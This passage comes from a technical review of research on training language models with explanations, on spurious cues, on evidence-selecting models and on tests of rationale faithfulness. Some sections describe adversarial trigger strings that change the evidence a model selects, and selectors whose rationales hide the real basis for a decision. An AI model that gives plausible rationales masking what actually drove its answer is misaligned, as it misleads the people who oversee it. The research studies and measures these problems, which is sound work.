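| BART-large | +2.2 ± 1.0 | −1.7 ± 1.2 | −3.7 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | +0.9 ± 1.5 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +0.8 ± 1.1 |
| T5-large | +2.0 ± 1.7 | +1.6 ± 1.3 | −1.3 ± 0.8 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that positive explanations work best, possibly because they stay closest to the topic of the right answer. Negative and combined explanations are about twice as long, but cutting them to the length of positive ones did not make them helpful to BART-large. The researchers say the other models follow a similar trend. This is true of BART-base and roughly true of T5-large, but GPT-2 medium gained most from combined explanations.

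These results are weak evidence about shortcuts. Ross and colleagues found 43 artifacts, none of them strong, in the commonsense training data, compared with 3,496 in SNLI. Without rationales, BART-large scored 49.0% on the hard subset and 48.3% on the whole test set, so the subset was no harder for the model than the whole set.

### Rationale-first training with a planted cue

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, report much larger benefits. They trained models to write an explanation before giving the label. Their version of e-SNLI has two labels, entailed and not entailed. For each cue, they selected 500 entailed training pairs that had it and 500 non-entailed pairs that did not, so the cue predicted the label perfectly. The 500 test pairs were an ordinary sample, in which the cue was almost useless for predicting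 the label.

The experiments used four cues: whether the input was longer than the median, whether its first verb was in the present tense, whether its first noun was plural, and which of two clusters it belonged to. A program had formed the clusters from numerical representations of the texts, and a person would struggle to notice which cluster a text was in.

To measure reliance on a cue, they calculated the correlation between the cue and the model's predictions on the test set. If half the test items have the cue and the model gives each answer half the time, this correlation is

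φ = 2*m* − 1,

where *m* is the share of predictions that match the cue. A model that always follows the cue has a correlation of 1, and a model that ignores it should be close to 0.

These are the e-SNLI results for the largest GPT-3 model, called Davinci, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Planted cue | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, explanation first | Correlation, labels only | Correlation, explanation first |
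|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 89.2% | – | – |
| Length | 69.8% | 76.2% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Present tense | 76.0% | 86.6% | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Cluster | 70.6% | 89.2% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Plural noun | 69.0% | 85.4% | 0.58 | 0.22 |

On average, a planted cue lowered accuracy by 20.3 points in the label-only models and 4.9 points in the explanation-first models. The average correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.18. Under the assumptions above, the share of predictions matching the cue fell from about 75% to 59%, where 50% would mean no reliance on the cue.

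Explanations also raised average accuracy with a cue from 69.1% to 79.1% in checking factual claims and from 67.9% to 70.4% in detecting offensive posts. They made almost no difference in choosing the more sensible of two sentences (91.9% and 91.7%), where even models trained only on labels relied little on the cues.

Training on explanations did little to reduce reliance on one cue that Ludan and colleagues tested, an "@" sign that appeared in every offensive training post and in no others. Over the whole test set, the model trained with explanations had an accuracy of 38.3%, compared with 42.6% for the label-only model, and the correlation with the cue fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. Ludan and colleagues nevertheless illustrate their approach with an example from this experiment, in which the model trained with explanations correctly labels a harmless post that contains a username. They suggest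 that the cue was especially easy to learn because the model only had to detect one symbol.

### How an explanation could compete with a cue

When a cue predicts the label perfectly, a model trained only on labels can bring its training loss close to zero by learning the cue, which leaves little training signal for learning anything else. A model trained to produce an explanation before the label must also predict the words of the explanation, which the cue alone does not determine. The explanation then usually reveals the label, so the cue does little to improve the label prediction.

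This account also predicts that the model will still rely on the cue to some extent. In the skewed data, every present-tense pair comes with an explanation of why something is entailed, so the model could use the tense to decide which kind of explanation to write. Ludan and colleagues did not test this directly, but in a related experiment they replaced each explanation with an irrelevant one, written for a different example with the same label.

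With three of the cues, irrelevant explanations raised average accuracy across e-SNLI and the factual claims by 2.9 points over label-only training, while real ones raised it by 10.3. Ludan and colleagues suggest that even irrelevant text may distract the model from the cue. A simpler possibility is that the irrelevant explanations still revealed the label through their wording, since they were swapped in from examples with the same label.

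On e-SNLI alone, the gain from irrelevant explanations averaged only 1.2 points across the three cues, with a gain of 6.8 for the cluster cue, a gain of 2.4 for length and a loss of 5.6 for tense. The results also seem to vary a lot between runs, so a 1.2-point gain is very weak evidence that irrelevant explanations help. With the tense cue, the label-only model scored 76.0% in the main experiment and 85.8% in this one, in what appears to be the same condition.

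The average correlations can also be misleading because positive and negative values cancel out. On e-SNLI, irrelevant explanations gave a lower average (0.13) than real ones (0.19), but that lower average combined a correlation of −0.30 for the cluster cue, meaning that the model tended to answer against the cue, with correlations above 0.3 for the other two cues.

### Weaker cues and smaller models

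Few cues in real datasets predict the label perfectly, so Ludan and colleagues varied how strongly the cluster cue correlated with the label in the training data. They did this with 1,000 and with 4,000 e-SNLI examples.

| Cue strength | 1,000 examples, labels only | Change with explanation first | 4,000 examples, labels only | Change with explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.4% | −4.6 | 94.4% | −4.6 |
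| 0.6 | 85.8% | −3.0 | 90.8% | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 84.2% | +2.8 | 88.4% | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | 81.0% | +5.8 | 83.2% | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | 61.4% | +18.4 | 58.8% | +28.8 |

Explanations lowered accuracy at cue strengths of 0.2 and 0.6 and raised it from 0.8 upward. A strength of 0.8 is high, since the cue then matches the label in about 90% of training examples. In SNLI, by comparison, a classifier using all the cues it could find in the hypothesis labeled 67% of items correctly.

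When the cue predicted the label perfectly, more data increased the advantage of explanations from 18.4 to 28.8 points. The larger training set gave the label-only model more distinct examples of a rule that always worked, and the model's accuracy fell. Models with 4,000 training examples went through them once instead of four times, so the total amount of training was the same.

Model size made a big difference. This table gives e-SNLI accuracy without a planted cue and the average over the four planted cues.

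| Model | Parameters | No cue, labels only | No cue, explanation first | Cue, labels only | Cue, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 110 million | 85.6% | 46.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| T5-base | 220 million | 86.6% | 55.6% | 68.2% | 45.2% |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 86.8% | 72.7% | 63.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 billion | 88.0% | 76.4% | 59.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 billion | 90.4% | 86.0% | 65.1% | 67.4% |
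| GPT-3 Curie | 13 billion | 91.4% | 88.2% | 70.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |

Training on explanations lowered the accuracy of the three smallest models whether or not there was a cue, yet Ludan and colleagues' two measures of robustness improved for all three. The cues lowered BART-base's accuracy by 30.6 points when it was trained on labels and by only 2.1 when it was trained on explanations, and the correlation between its predictions and the cues fell from 0.79 to 0.41. But the model trained on explanations was already below chance without a cue, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall. A model that answers at random also has a correlation of about zero. These measures are evidence of robustness only when the model can still do the task.

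Prompting with a few examples that lacked the cue also helped. Ludan and colleagues put ten ordinary e-SNLI examples in the prompts of Davinci models that had learned the cues when fine-tuned on labels alone. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.8%, nearly two thirds of the gain from training on 1,000 explanations. When they added explanations to the ten examples, accuracy rose only to 74.4%.

### Why the two studies disagree

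Ross and colleagues found gains of a point or two, and often losses, whereas Ludan and colleagues found gains of 13 points with explanations from the same source. Their experiments differ in several ways, and neither isolates the cause of the difference in results.

Cue strength is the best-supported explanation for the difference between the two studies. Ludan and colleagues varied it while keeping the model, task and order the same, and explanations went from hurting to helping as the cue got stronger. Ross and colleagues used SNLI's natural cues, which are many and mostly weak. If those cues fall below the threshold at which explanations start to help, Ludan and colleagues' results would predict small losses. Cue strength does not explain the gains that Ross and colleagues found with 1,000 examples, and the threshold comes from one cue in one task.

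The effect of training on explanations may also depend on the kind of cue. A planted cue such as tense has no bearing on the label, so a model can ignore it without losing useful information. In SNLI, many cues are words like "not" that a model needs to judge the sentence pair. Explanations may well mention these words, so training on explanations is less likely to teach a model to ignore them.

More training data reduced the benefit of rationales in Ross and colleagues' experiments but increased it in Ludan and colleagues', so the amount of data cannot explain the disagreement by itself. The two trends are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of examples added. Adding SNLI pairs gives a model trained only on labels more counterexamples to each cue to learn from, but when a cue always predicts the label, adding examples provides no counterexamples.

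Model size may account for the largest gains, since only Ludan and colleagues tested models with more than a billion parameters. But the studies also disagree on small models. With 1,000 e-SNLI examples and no planted cue, Ludan and colleagues' BART-base fell from 85.6% to 46.2% when it had to explain first. Ross and colleagues' BART-base, which answered first, gained 0.2 points. The order of the output could explain this difference, because a model that explains first must base its answer on its explanation, even if the explanation is nonsense. However, the training also differed. Ross and colleagues added label-only copies of each pair and trained for up to 50 passes through the data, while Ludan and colleagues used no such copies and trained for four passes.

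Neither study tests whether the rationales are faithful, that is, whether they accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Ludan and colleagues use them only as a training signal and do not claim that they explain the model's decisions. Training could reduce a model's reliance on a cue even if its rationales are unfaithful.

### Large answer-first gains in a third study

The disagreement is harder to resolve because answer-first training produced large gains for Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*. Although the title mentions prompting, they fine-tuned models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters on a third of the training data from e-SNLI and ANLI. The models learned to produce outputs such as "No it is neutral because", followed by an explanation.

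On the SNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, BART-base's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 84.3%, and that of the three-billion-parameter T5 rose from 84.0% to 89.7%. On pairs with revised premises, BART-base gained 15 points. Ross and colleagues had found that, with larger training sets, rationales lowered BART-base's accuracy on the same hypothesis-only subset. Both studies used the same order, the same model and plenty of data, so these can't explain why their results differ.

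The answer format may explain some of the improvement. Kavumba and colleagues trained their models to output "yes" or "no" before the exact label. In a test with T0, their largest model, this step alone raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%, and adding explanations raised it to 91.6%. They also trained on ANLI, whose items are designed so that common cues don't work, but the label-only models were trained on that data too.

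Results on HANS were mixed. BART-large's score on the constituent rule rose from 22.4% to 63.8%, while the three-billion-parameter T5's score fell from 38.6% to 17.1%. Some models scored 0%, so these figures probably cover only pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis. If so, a model could improve its score just by answering "entailment" less often.

Kavumba and colleagues argue that explanations stop models from using cues, but their evidence is weak. When they trained T0 on hypotheses alone, it scored 63.7% if trained with labels only and 33.1%, which is chance, if trained with labels and explanations. They conclude that the second model did not learn the cues. But that model had to choose the label before explaining it, and the cues would have helped it choose. Its chance-level score suggests that it failed to learn the labels at all.

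Their control with unrelated explanations points to the same problem. Replacing the explanations with random words reduced accuracy to 0%, and replacing them with unrelated sentences reduced it to 0.04%. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so these models were almost certainly not producing usable labels. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, shuffled rationales lowered BART-large's score on ordinary SNLI by 0.6 points.

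They also report that explanations weaken the association in the training data between words such as "frowning" and the label "contradiction". Adding explanations doesn't change the hypotheses or labels, so the weaker association must come from how they counted the longer outputs.

### Changing only the order

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared training models to write a rationale before the answer with training them to write it after, keeping the rest of the training the same. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns from the output of a larger teacher. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote rationales for three sets of multiple-choice questions, and three student models were trained on them. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would score 20%.

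| Student | Labels only | Rationale first | Answer first | Rationale first, words shuffled | Answer first, words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% | 34.6% | 69.6% |
| Phi-1.5 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.6% | 19.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 70.6% | 72.6% | 25.8% | 71.1% |

Every student model scored higher on all three datasets when trained to give the answer before the rationale rather than after it, by between 0.6 and 9 points. The students therefore did not need to reason before answering to benefit from the rationales. The last two columns show results from training on rationales whose words were in random order. This made little difference when the answer came first, but when it came last, the students had to write gibberish before answering, and their accuracy fell sharply.

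A further test cut each rationale, averaging about 36 tokens, to the 15 tokens that most influenced the answer. These tokens worked about as well as the full rationale when placed after the answer. Fifteen words that were only similar in meaning to the answer gave almost no benefit. Ross and colleagues found that explanations from other examples did not help either. A model trained to give the answer first therefore seems to need the right words for the example, but not a coherent argument.

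This makes it less likely that answer-first training teaches a method of reasoning. It may instead direct the model to the parts of the input that matter, which could weaken or strengthen a shortcut, depending on the words. Wadhwa and colleagues measured only ordinary accuracy, so their results do not show which order makes a model rely less on cues. The comparison of orders is also imperfect because some of the teacher's rationales begin with "The answer is B because", and a student that learns to write this before its final answer has in effect answered first.

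Nobody appears to have trained the same model in both orders while varying the strength of a cue, an experiment that would settle the matter.

### Explanations written by models

Human explanations are expensive, so recent work mostly trains on rationales written by a language model. Ludan and colleagues tested this with their planted cues, using GPT-3 to write an explanation for each training item from ten human examples and the item's correct label. On e-SNLI, these explanations raised accuracy by 10.1 points over label-only training, compared with 13.1 for human ones. Model-written explanations can therefore help too, at least when the cue perfectly predicts the label.

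Training on model-written rationales often lowers accuracy on ordinary data. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, including some for inference, using 20,000 rationales per dataset from GPT-3.5. The model wrote its rationale before its answer. Accuracy was lower than with training on labels alone on 11 of the 18 datasets, but it was more than 40 points higher on all four sets of mathematical problems. Harder tasks generally gained more.

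To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length. Accuracy returned to the level of label-only training, so the harm came from the rationales' content, not the extra length. They then examined 100 items that the label-only models got right and the rationale-trained models got wrong. In 75 of them the rationale was illogical or missed the point, and in another 23 it mostly restated the question. In one example, the rationale for classifying a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference as business news was that it concerned a company's decisions, but the correct category was technology.

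The answer contradicted the rationale in only two of the 100 cases, but a model that produced its answer first and then a rationale to fit it would show the same agreement. Zhu and colleagues did not test for shortcuts. Their selection method could even let shortcuts into the training data, because they kept any rationale that led to the correct answer, and GPT-3.5 can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning.

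*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) proposes training the student model on incorrect rationales as well as correct ones. The student learns to answer only after a correct rationale and a statement that "the rationale is right". When the rationale is wrong, the student learns to revise it. The aim is to tie the answer to valid reasoning rather than to surface features of the question. But the student still sees the question when it answers, so it can still use cues in the question.

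## Experiments with models that must select evidence before answering

An alternative to writing a rationale is to hide most of the input from the part of the model that answers. One component, the selector, picks sentences or words from a passage, and a second, the predictor, answers from that selection alone, together with the question if there is one. If *x* is the passage and *m*(*x*) is a mask with a 1 for each unit the selector keeps and a 0 for each it drops, then

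answer = predictor( *m*(*x*) ⊙ *x* ),

where ⊙ means that the zeros blank out the dropped text.

If the selector drops a distractor sentence, the predictor cannot match that sentence's words with the question. The selection also contains only words from the passage, whereas a written rationale can contain anything, including a phrase that reveals the label. But the selector receives the whole passage, so it has to recognize the distractor. The training data usually doesn't mark which sentences are evidence. The two components are trained together on the right answers, and the selector learns to keep whatever helps the predictor.

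### Adding text to five tasks

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) compared models that select evidence before answering with an ordinary BERT model that reads the full input, using five tasks. In FEVER, the model decides whether a passage supports a claim. In MultiRC, it answers questions about several sentences, recast as yes/no items. The other three tasks are SQuAD and two sets of reviews, which the model rates for a beer's appearance or a hotel's cleanliness. The main selector, VIB, ranks the sentences or words and keeps a preset share: 40% of the sentences on FEVER, 20% on MultiRC and 70% on SQuAD, and 10 to 15% of the words in reviews.

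At test time, they added one of three kinds of text: random words, a random Wikipedia sentence or a distractor sentence written for the item. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the distractor was "Jason Bourne was unmarried." SQuAD's distractors came from AddOneSent, and a positive beer review might have "The tea looks horrible" added to it. Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only a point or two. The table shows the effect of the distractors, averaged over placement at the start and at the end. Scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest.

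| Dataset | Full input | With distractor | VIB | With distractor | VIB trained on human evidence | With distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7% | 77.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiRC | 70.7% | 63.0% | 65.4% | 63.6% | 68.7% | 63.7% |
| SQuAD | 87.2% | 59.1% | 77.1% | 56.5% | 86.5% | 56.5% |
| Beer | 93.8% | 59.5% | 93.8% | 88.0% | – | – |
| Hotel | 99.5% | 79.3% | 94.0% | 59.3% | – | – |

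On FEVER, the distractor lowered VIB's accuracy by 5.2 points and the full-input model's by 12.8, and VIB then scored higher. The benefit was much larger on the beer reviews. On MultiRC and SQuAD, VIB's smaller drops are misleading because it started from a lower score. With the distractor, the two models scored within a point of each other on MultiRC. On SQuAD, VIB lost 20.6 points and the full-input model lost 28.1, but the full-input model still scored higher, at 59.1% against 56.5%. A selector that keeps 70% of the sentences is also unlikely to exclude a distractor.

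On hotel reviews, selection made the added sentences more harmful. Chen and colleagues traced this to the adjectives in those sentences. When they added a sentence saying that "my car" was dirty or clean, VIB kept the adjective 98.5% of the time. It kept "old" or "new" half the time, and in the beer reviews it kept "horrible" or "fabulous" only 20.5% of the time. The selector had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness, whatever they described. Hiding the rest of the text probably added to the harm, since a predictor given "dirty" without "car" cannot distinguish it from a comment about the hotel.

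### What the selectors kept

Gold rationale F1 is the F1 score of the selected text against the evidence that people marked. The attack capture rate is the share of the added text that the selector keeps, averaged over items. When only one sentence is added, this is how often the selector keeps that sentence. The ideal rate is zero.

Training the selector on human-marked evidence raised gold rationale F1 on MultiRC from 15.8% to 36.1%, but it also raised the attack capture rate from 35.8% to 58.7%. The table shows the same pattern on FEVER with the distractor at the start of the passage. For the last two rows, Chen and colleagues also inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the selector for keeping them.

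| Selector | Kept the marked evidence | Kept the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| VIB | 66% | 56% |
| VIB with human evidence | 88% | 88% |
| VIB with rejection training | 71% | 9% |
| VIB with both | 89% | 30% |

A selector that kept 40% of the sentences at random would keep the distractor about 40% of the time. Both selectors without rejection training kept it more often than that, so they ranked it above an average sentence of the passage.

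Chen and colleagues suggest only that the model may overfit to the human evidence. A more specific explanation is that the sentences people mark as evidence tend to resemble the claim, and ordinary training passages rarely contain other sentences that do. A selector trained on these markings could then learn a shortcut, choosing whichever sentence looks most like the claim. This shortcut would favor the distractor, which is an altered copy of the claim.

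Rejection training supplies the missing counterexamples. It raised VIB's accuracy on FEVER with the distractor from 82.6% to 87.0%, 0.6 points below its score without one. The same extra sentences helped a full-input model that learned to mark evidence as a side task much less, raising its accuracy from 77.1% to 78.7%. The benefit therefore seems to depend on removing the rejected text. But the random sentences added in training were off topic, and many of the distractors name a different person from the one in the passage. The selector may have learned to drop sentences that don't fit their surroundings, a rule that would not remove a misleading sentence about Jennifer Lopez herself.

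The distractor's position also has a large effect that is hidden by the averages. On SQuAD, VIB's F1 fell from 77.1% to 72.1% with the distractor at the end of the passage, but to 40.9% with it at the start. The original AddOneSent test always puts the distractor at the end, so VIB would have looked almost unaffected on that test. Selectors can evidently learn position bias, as ordinary models do.

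### Guiding attention without hiding text

Human highlights can also shape a model that keeps the full input. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT's attention weights, which determine how much information the model takes from each word, to favor the words that e-SNLI's workers had highlighted or used in their explanations. One premise has a dog swimming towards a camera, the hypothesis has a dog sleeping in his bed, and the explanation is that a dog cannot sleep while he swims. Four words in the pair match the explanation: "dog" twice, "swims" and "sleeping". Each gets a target weight *d* of 1/4, and every other word gets zero. The training loss is

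label loss + (λ/*H*) Σₕ Σᵢ (*a*ₕᵢ − *d*ᵢ)²,

where *a*ₕᵢ is the weight that attention head *h* gives to word *i*, *H* is the number of heads trained this way, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training three heads worked best.

Averaged over 25 runs, accuracy rose from 89.77% to 90.17% on SNLI and from 79.36% to 80.15% on its hard subset. It rose by 0.84 points on mismatched MultiNLI, 0.91 on matched MultiNLI and 1.59 on HANS, though the HANS gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy did not improve on Adversarial NLI. With shuffled targets, accuracy on SNLI and its hard subset fell below the baseline, so the choice of words mattered.

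Stacey and colleagues point out that the hard subset gained about twice as much as ordinary SNLI. But BERT also made about twice as many errors there, and the method removed just under 4% of the errors on each set. That looks more like a small general improvement than a specific reduction in hypothesis-only shortcuts. With all twelve heads trained, the share of attention on the premise and the marker after it rose from 22.9% to 50.9%. This shift is desirable in a model meant to use both sentences, but a model can attend to a word without basing its answer on it.

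A model can learn to select evidence that matches human highlights without becoming more robust. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trained a selector and a task model together on e-SNLI. The loss rewards selections that match human highlights, and it rewards the task model for doing well on the selected words alone and badly on the remaining words. Adding these terms raised the selections' F1 against human highlights from 0.254 to 0.792 and made the model's confidence depend more on the selected words. But accuracy fell from 74.65% to 74.10% on MultiNLI and from 67.09% to 66.06% on HANS. Even when the model gave a wrong label, its selections matched the human highlights with an F1 of 0.70.

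Their comparison with earlier systems also shows that strictly hiding the unselected text lowers scores in inference. FRESH, which trains a selector first and then a predictor on its output, had an F1 of 72.9% on e-SNLI, averaged across labels, while several systems that read everything scored about 90%. Training FRESH's selector on human highlights raised its score only to 73.4%.

### Answers encoded in the selection

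The main objection to the two-stage design is that the selector can determine the answer itself, by a shortcut if one is available, and pass it on through what it selects. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe two ways this can happen. In the first, the selection works as a code. For example, the selector might keep words near the start of a review for one label and near the end for the other, so the predictor would need only their positions. To test whether selections contain such information, they trained a classifier to predict a model's decisions from the mask alone, without the words. For one jointly trained system, the classifier was right 69% of the time on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, but did no better than chance on a medical dataset. For FRESH, whose components are trained separately, it was right 54%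 of the time on the film reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the predictor may not use this information even where it exists.

In the second case, the selected words look like a sensible reason but did not produce the decision. Suppose "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in the training data, and a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector can classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", from which the predictor reaches the same answer. Anyone inspecting the selection would see an ordinary mistake about a negative word and miss the effect of "Iran".

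The human highlights in e-SNLI could train a selector to reveal the label through its choice of words. Highlights for neutral pairs never include words from the premise, so a selector that copies this convention has to classify a pair as neutral or not before it selects anything. The predictor can then infer that a pair is neutral when no premise words are selected.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, using images of handwritten digits. L2X, a system that trains a selector and a predictor together, identified the digit 96.0% of the time from a single selected pixel. The selector had already classified the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's location. A separately trained evaluator given the same pixels was 11.4% accurate, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

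A jointly trained selector can also leave out the variable that determines which evidence to use. For example, if a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk, the selector can pass on only the relevant image, and the predictor can infer the test result from which image it receives. In artificial data with this structure, three jointly trained systems kept the deciding variable between 24% and 62% of the time.

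Their remedy is to train the predictor on random selections instead of the selector's, so the two cannot develop a shared code. The resulting system, REAL-X, scored 93.8% on the digits and 86.7% with the independent evaluator, and it always kept the deciding variable in the artificial data. This answers the first form of the objection well, but it does not address the second. "Disappointed" does suggest a negative review, so a predictor trained on random selections would also predict one from that word. The method also would not remove a dataset's own artifacts. If "not" predicts contradiction in SNLI, the predictor will learn that from random selections, and training will favor a selector that picks "not".

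The selector and predictor can also develop a code by accident. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a beer review from which the selector kept only a period. If a selector happens to keep periods more often in positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a period as positive, and joint training then rewards the selector for keeping more of them. This can happen even if periods and sentiment are uncorrelated in the dataset. To prevent it, Liu, Niu and colleagues train an attacker to select text that makes the predictor give the wrong label, and train the predictor to favor neither label on those selections. On beer reviews, the selected text then matched human-annotated evidence more closely in all nine settings, by up to 9.0 F1 points.

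One supporting experiment is weaker than it appears. A predictor trained on a random tenth of each review reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while one trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same fragments. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorized the fragments.

Attacks can also change the evidence a model selects without changing its answer. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) used full access to the model to search for short strings of words that would do this when inserted into a text. After they inserted "yet coincidentally first as given" into a beer review, the model still gave the right rating but selected plainly irrelevant words. Across five models and five datasets, selections generally moved toward the inserted strings or meaningless words.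 Stronger encoders, training on human-selected evidence, and training that had made the answers more robust did not prevent this.

If the answer stays the same when the evidence becomes nonsense, the predictor may be relying on something other than the meaning of the selected words. It may also be using the remaining real evidence, because Zhang and colleagues usually changed only part of the selection. The FEVER results are similarly ambiguous. When VIB kept neither the marked evidence nor the distractor, it still got 77.7% of items right, compared with 50.7% for always giving the more common answer. Cues in the claim, other relevant sentences or an answer encoded in the selection could each explain this.

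Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order of selection and prediction. The predictor answers from the full text, and the selector then looks for a passage from which the same predictor gives the same answer. The selection can no longer influence the answer, and accuracy does not suffer. However, the predictor is no longer protected from distractors, because its input includes them.

### Language models that gather evidence first

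Some recent systems keep evidence selection separate from answering. In *ClueWeaver* (2026), which answers questions about long stories, one language model selects paragraphs and a second answers from them, citing the paragraphs it used. More often, a single model quotes evidence and then answers with the whole prompt still available. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has the model reason about how the passages lead to the answer, then extract the useful information, then answer. The model can therefore settle on an answer before it extracts anything. The model is also instructed to use its own knowledge if the passages do not help.

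Training can reward the choice of evidence directly. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that seven reasoning models copied long stretches of the prompt into their reasoning, and copied more as the prompt grew. On arithmetic problems buried in 64,000 tokens of text, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 55 to 64% right when less than 40% of its reasoning was copied text. Accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero as copying increased further. When the model answered correctly, it tended to copy more from the relevant text and less from the rest. Difficulty finding the relevant text in a long prompt could cause both the copying and the errors, although the pattern held among problems that needed the same number of steps.

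They then trained three Qwen3.5 models by reinforcement learning with the reward

*R* = accuracy + α × overlap with key evidence − β × overlap with distracting text,

where overlap is the share of short word sequences in the reasoning that also appear in that part of the prompt. The last two terms closely parallel gold rationale F1 and the attack capture rate. Fang and colleagues include the penalty because a model could earn the evidence reward by copying everything, much as Chen and colleagues' selector learned to keep both the evidence and the distractor. The full reward improved average accuracy on five benchmarks by up to 4.6 points over a reward for accuracy alone. *GRACE* (2026) likewise uses training data with supporting passages, distracting passages and marked key sentences.

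Such rewards depend on training questions that require the marked evidence. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to write and revise a record of its evidence before answering. It discards any example in which one piece of evidence provides most of the benefit of the full set. This filter targets the flaw that let models that read only one paragraph succeed on HotpotQA. It cannot ensure that the final answer comes from the recorded evidence, because the model still has access to the original text when it answers.

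## Tests of whether a written rationale reports what decided the answer

A model that writes out its evidence before answering can still base its answer on something else in the prompt. The rationale can be plausible either way, so reading it won't reveal this. Researchers therefore change, for example, the input, the rationale or a cue, and observe whether the answer and the rationale change together. They first tested models fine-tuned on SNLI and commonsense questions, and later large language models, whose written reasoning before an answer is called a chain of thought.

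### Explanations that contradict each other

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for inputs that make a model contradict itself. One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model answered "entailment" and explained that snowboarding is done outside. For "The guy is outside", it answered "contradiction" and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

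To find contradictory explanations, the researchers trained a second model to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. They turned each explanation the tested model had written into its opposite, either by deleting "not" or by using the typical wording of another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". The second model then proposed a hypothesis that might elicit the opposite explanation, and the researchers checked whether the tested model wrote that explanation word for word.

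Researchers searched for contradictory explanations, starting from SNLI's 9,824 test items, and found 540 distinct pairs. In a sample of 100 pairs, 82 of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 usable pairs. The search missed contradictions that were worded differently. But the researchers found no contradictions when they looked by hand, so they may be rare in ordinary use.

A contradiction can mean that an explanation misreports the decision or that the decision itself was faulty, and Camburu and colleagues did not try to distinguish the two. A faulty decision is more likely here, because the model, the e-SNLI pipeline, chose its label from the explanation alone.

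### Answers and rationales that depend on the same words

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested T5 models that output an answer and then a rationale. They reasoned that if the two are connected inside the model, whatever disturbs one should disturb the other.

One test was to add increasing amounts of random noise to the numerical representations of the input words. When asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible rationale under moderate noise. With more noise, it gave no valid answer, and its rationale became "a hamburger is a hamburger". On SNLI and two versions of a commonsense dataset, answers and rationales broke down at similar noise levels.

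The other test used gradients to rank the input words by how much they affected the answer, hid up to 30% of them, starting with the highest-ranked, and retrained the model. This made the rationales worse than hiding random words did. Likewise, hiding the words that most affected the rationale made the answers worse.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these results as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test is particularly easy to pass, since noise that makes the input unreadable would also ruin two unrelated outputs. The answer and rationale are also connected because the model writes the rationale to fit an answer it has already given. Suppose a model chooses "contradiction" because of the word "not" and then uses the same word in a sensible explanation. Hiding "not" would damage both outputs, so the model would pass the test while using a shortcut.

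### Rationales that help predict the answer

Another approach is to check whether an observer can predict a model's answer better with its explanation than without it. The difficulty is that an explanation's wording often gives the answer away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that allows for this. Their observer is a second T5 model, trained to predict the first model's answers. For each item, they calculate

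gain = (1 if the observer is right given the input and the explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is right given the input alone, otherwise 0).

They then split the items by whether the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, average the gain within each group, and take the mean of the two averages.

On SNLI, human explanations scored 4.3 points. A T5 model that wrote its explanations without seeing its own label scored −15.8, meaning they misled the observer. One that wrote them after seeing its label scored 4.3, the same as humans. That score is uncertain by about four points either way, perhaps partly because few explanations keep the answer hidden and those few determine half of the score.

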